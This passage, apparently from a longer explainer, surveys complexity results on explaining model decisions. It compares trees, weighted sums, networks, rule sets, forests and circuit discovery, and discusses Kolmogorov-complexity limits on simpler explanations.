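- **Smallest sufficient reason:** A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are. Here M and D are enough, because everyone with fewer than two missed payments and a debt of 20 or less gets a loan. Neither guarantees it alone.
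- **Count:** If someone knows only some of the inputs, how many combinations of the others lead to a given output? If the lender knows only that the debt is 20 or less, three of the four combinations of M and I lead to a loan.

A refused applicant would probably want to know the smallest change, while a regulator might use sufficient reasons to check whether a single fact can decide a case. The count gives a probability only if all combinations are equally likely, which they rarely are.

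### Polynomial time, NP and #P

A program solves a problem in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. For 50 yes-or-no inputs, the square is 2,500, but trying every combination takes more than a quadrillion steps, and each additional input doubles that number.

NP is a class of yes-or-no problems in which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one takes a very long time. For example, running a network once is enough to check a claim that changing three particular inputs would reverse its output. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for any of them would solve all the others too, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. #P is the matching class of counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are.

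Two more complexity classes matter for sufficient reasons. For problems in coNP, a program can quickly check a counterexample. If someone claims that two input values guarantee an output, one case with the same two values and a different output refutes the claim. Σ₂ᵖ includes problems such as finding a small set of inputs that has no counterexample. These are probably harder than NP-complete problems, because even checking a proposed answer can be hard.

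Barceló and colleagues proved the following results:

| Question | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

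Networks are never easier to explain than trees or weighted sums, which fits their reputation for being hard to interpret. Trees and weighted sums each have one hard entry, so neither is easier to explain than the other in general.

### Why a smallest reason is harder to find in a tree

For a weighted sum, ranking the inputs by contribution is enough to answer two of the questions. Suppose a model outputs yes if 5a + 3b + 2c + d is at least 6, and all four inputs are 1, so the total is 11. Changing a, which contributes the most, to 0 lowers the total to 6, which is still a yes. Changing b as well lowers it to 3, so the smallest change that reverses the output is two inputs. The same ranking gives the smallest sufficient reason. Knowing that a is 1 guarantees a total of at least 5, which is not enough for a yes, but knowing that b is also 1 guarantees at least 8.

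The ranking doesn't help with counting, because several small contributions can outweigh a large one. But this entry in the table is less serious than it looks. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can tabulate how many combinations give each total. Even if the weights have very many digits, it can approximate the count closely in polynomial time. Barceló and colleagues show that neither shortcut works for networks in general.

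A decision tree has no single ranking of its inputs, because the value of knowing one depends on which others are known. A program can easily check a proposed reason by confirming that it contradicts every path ending in the opposite output. It can also find a reason by starting with all the inputs and going through them one at a time, dropping each one if the rest still guarantee the output. The resulting reason has no unnecessary inputs, but it may not be the smallest possible.

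In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) describe a tree that recognizes Cattleya orchids by four facts: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and a growth pattern called sympodial. For a plant with all four, fragrance and growth pattern are enough to classify it as a Cattleya. But a program that drops fragrance first must keep all three of the other facts.

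A single decision can also have an enormous number of sufficient reasons. Audemard and colleagues counted 482,185,073,664 for one tree's classification of an image of a handwritten digit, and some of them had few pixels in common. A person who sees one reason learns little about the rest, but a program can quickly find the pixels that appear in every reason and those that appear in none.

Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow and deep networks. The classes in the table can't distinguish the two, because a few layers already make every question hard. Using a finer theory and limiting the length of the weights, they showed that finding the smallest change is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. This result depends on a further unproven assumption, and it does not show that each extra layer makes a network harder to explain.

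### Needless tests on a tree's path

A tree's path always guarantees its output, but some tests on the path may be unnecessary. For example, a tree that outputs yes if x₁ or x₂ is true can test x₁ first and then, if x₁ is false, test x₂. If x₁ is false and x₂ is true, the path includes both facts, although x₂ alone guarantees a yes. Testing x₂ first creates the same problem when x₂ is false and x₁ is true.

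Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that a path in a decision tree can contain arbitrarily many tests that aren't needed to explain its prediction. Every tree that correctly computes "x₁ or x₂ or ... or xₘ" has a path with m tests where one would be enough, so with 20 inputs, 19 of the tests on that path are redundant.

Paths with needless tests are common in practice. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) found one in a textbook tree with only three paths, which sorts drawings into crosses and circles. Izza and colleagues found them even in published trees from programs such as GOSDT, which search for the best small tree. There, 55 to 75 percent of the paths contained needless tests, and one path tested five facts when two were enough. In some trees learned from larger datasets, needless facts outnumbered necessary ones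 by more than seven to one.

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means having short explanations. But their programs remove the needless tests almost instantly. Shapiro's third format for explaining chess positions had already left out tests that didn't affect the outcome.

### Rule lists and rule sets

In a rule list such as the lending example, meeting a rule's conditions may not guarantee its output, because an earlier rule may apply first. Unordered rule sets have a similar problem when two rules with different outputs apply to the same case and the program has to break the tie.

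Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) show in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* that if rules with different outputs never overlap, people can find a sufficient reason by hand by pointing to the rule that applied. The three Florida rules meet this condition because they all predict a new charge. But Siala and colleagues found that well-known programs learn rule sets in which rules with different outputs do overlap, and they cite earlier work showing that finding a sufficient reason in a rule list is NP-hard.

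Rules can also make it harder to find the smallest change that would alter a prediction. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) proves that some explanations are harder to compute for rule sets than for trees. For example, two of the three Florida rules apply to a 19-year-old man with five prior offenses, and both predict a new charge. If he were 30, the rule about prior offenses would still apply, and if he had no prior offenses, the rule about young men would. If he were 21 with two prior offenses, neither would apply, but the third rule would, and it also predicts a new charge. This is easy to work out for three rules, but with hundreds, a program may have to try a huge number of combinations of changes.

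In a tree, each path to the opposite output gives a full set of conditions for reversing the decision, so a program only has to find the path that requires the fewest changes. However, a tree may need far more space than a rule set to express the same decisions. "Polynomial time" means polynomial in the size of the model, so a question can be easy to answer for a tree partly because the tree is so large.

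### Many small trees and two weighted sums

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares single models with ensembles that vote. For a forest, finding the smallest change becomes NP-complete, counting becomes #P-complete, and finding the smallest sufficient reason becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Computing Shapley values, a popular way to divide the credit for an output among the inputs, also becomes hard. For a single tree, they can be computed in polynomial time if the inputs are independent.

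Bassan and colleagues show that forests remain hard to explain even when each tree's size has a fixed limit. For example, a puzzle might have 100 conditions such as "x₁ is true, x₄ is false or x₇ is true". A tree with three tests can check one condition, so a forest can contain one such tree for each condition, plus 99 trees that always vote no. The majority vote is yes only if all 100 conditions hold, so finding an input that produces a yes means solving the puzzle. Deciding whether a puzzle of this kind has a solution is a standard NP-complete problem.

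Forests with fewer trees are easier to explain. Each input leads to one leaf in every tree, so a program can explain a small forest by checking every combination of leaves. The random forest that Jo and colleagues trained on German credit records has about 90 leaves per tree. Three such trees have about 729,000 combinations, which a computer can easily check, but all 100 trees have about 10¹⁹⁵. Bassan and colleagues prove that several kinds of explanation take polynomial time to compute if the number of trees is small.

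This doesn't work for weighted sums, where just two models are enough to make explanations hard. Suppose each input determines whether a certain number is included in a total. One model outputs yes if the total is at least 1,000, and the other outputs yes if it is at most 1,000. Both output yes only if the total is exactly 1,000. Finding numbers that add up to an exact target is another NP-complete problem, although it is hard only when the numbers are very long. Either model alone is easy to explain, because its inputs have a single ranking.

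### Finding circuits inside networks

These questions treat a network as a whole, but researchers who study language models usually look for circuits. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked how hard it is to find a small circuit, meaning a small set of neurons that can reproduce the network's output by itself. The problem is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit has to work for every input. It remains hard even for shallow networks, and no fast method always finds a circuit close to the smallest size.

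They did find an easier goal, which is a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. The method starts with the whole network and removes neurons one at a time, in any order, until the output changes. The neurons left just before that change form a working circuit, and the last neuron removed is essential to it. Many of the others may be unnecessary.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that common search methods, which remove one component at a time, are good at finding this looser kind of circuit. This would explain why these circuits often contain unnecessary parts and fail on new inputs. The circuit for choosing between two names in GPT-2 small had similar problems.

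Fast methods are still possible if researchers give up the guarantee. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places examined in the model. If NP-complete problems have no fast solution, no fast method can always find the smallest circuit, but some may often find a useful one. Adolfi and colleagues also show that a program can quickly find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another. Labeling individual neurons, as Cammarata and others have done, may therefore be easier in principle than finding the circuits they form.

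### Parity as a tree and as a network

The type of model alone does little to determine how hard its decisions are to explain, because the same decisions can be simple in one form and enormous in another. An extreme example is parity, where the output is yes if an odd number of inputs are 1. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, point out that changing any single input reverses the output, so one change is always enough. But the only sufficient reason for an output contains every input, since one unknown input could change the answer.

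In a tree for the parity of 20 inputs, every path must therefore test all 20. The tree needs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves.

A network can do the same job with 20 hidden threshold units, which output 1 if their weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The first unit is active if at least one input is 1, the second if at least two inputs are 1, and so on. The output adds the first unit, subtracts the second, adds the third, and so on. If five inputs are 1, the first five units are active and the result is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the number of 1s is odd. If six inputs are 1, the result is 0. This network has 440 parameters, and a few sentences explain it completely.

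Another input would add one unit to the network but double the number of leaves in the tree. Unfolding a network into a tree can therefore make it exponentially larger. One way to unfold a network like the lending example is to test whether each hidden neuron is above zero, then use the weighted sum for that pattern of results. Two neurons give at most four patterns, while 20 can give more than a million. Each test would also compare a weighted sum with zero, which is harder to understand than a test such as "debt exceeds 20".

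Converting a tree into a network is much cheaper. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the lending tree becomes

score = max(0, M + I − 1) + max(0, 1 − M − D)

The lender makes the loan if the score is 1. The first hidden neuron is active only if M and I are both true, and the second only if M and D are both false. Barceló and colleagues prove that networks can efficiently reproduce any combination of "and", "or" and "not". Questions about networks are so hard in general because a network can therefore contain any logical puzzle. But this network is no harder to understand than the seven-node tree it came from.

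### Whether a simpler explanation must be wrong

Rudin argued that an explanation separate from the model must be wrong in some cases. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a mathematical version of this argument using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes something. If an explanation has a clearly lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model, the two must give different outputs for at least one input. If they always agreed, the short program for the explanation would also compute the model's outputs, so the model could not be more complex than the explanation.

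This applies only to explanations of the whole model. An explanation of one region can be both simpler and exact, like the formula for the original applicant in the lending network. The theorem also guarantees only that a simpler explanation is wrong for at least one input. Suppose a network adds modulo 113 correctly except for ten pairs of numbers, for which it gives random wrong answers. "It adds modulo 113" is simpler than a full description and is wrong for only ten of the 12,769 inputs, or less than 0.1 percent.

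Rao also makes a stronger claim about random functions, where each combination of yes-or-no inputs has a random output. The claim, which is incorrect as stated, is that any explanation even slightly simpler than such a function must be wrong for at least a quarter of the combinations. With 20 inputs, a table could store all but 1,000 of the 1,048,576 answers and guess "no" for the rest. It would be shorter than the full table but wrong for only about 500 combinations. Rao's proof works only for explanations less than about 18 percent as long as the full table.

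A network can have many parameters and still have low Kolmogorov complexity. Its parameters provide one way to compute its outputs, so they set an upper limit on that complexity, but a much shorter program may exist. For example, a one-line program can replace the addition network if the network gets every sum right. No general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, so researchers can't use the theorem to find out how short an exact explanation of a language model could be.

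Rao counts any function with the right outputs as a perfect explanation. By this standard, "add the numbers and take the remainder" fully explains the addition network, even though it leaves out the circles and frequencies that researchers wanted to discover. An exact account of how the network computes its answers could be much longer than an exact account of the answers.

Rao concludes that no regulation can achieve unrestricted AI capabilities, understandable explanations and negligible error at once. The theorem supports this only if "negligible" means no errors. It doesn't rule out a simple explanation that is wrong about one case in a million, although for some uses even that could matter.

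### Worst cases and human readers

Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their classification is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions depend on people. They analyzed only the worst case, so an NP-complete problem can still be easy for the models people use, and programs often solve large examples. For example, finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for trees in general, but anyone can do it for the lending tree.

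Conversely, a question can be easy for a computer and difficult for a person. A program can quickly find the smallest change to an input that would change a tree's output, even if the tree has a million leaves and nobody could read it. In experiments with rules, people found it harder to answer questions about changing a fact than to predict an output.

An explanation that is easy to find may be too long to understand. A program can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a weighted sum's output, but if the sum has 1,000 similar inputs, that reason may contain hundreds of them. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel therefore consider the length of explanations separately from how hard they are to compute. They call a type of model interpretable only if every output has a sufficient reason below some fixed length. Among commonly used models, only trees with a small limit on their depth meet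 this standard.

Other models could also meet this condition. In a majority vote among five inputs, three matching votes guarantee the result, although a tree for the same vote needs a path with five tests. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel also prove that if every output of a model with yes-or-no inputs has a sufficient reason of at most three inputs, 54 reasons are enough to explain all its outputs, even if the model has thousands of inputs.
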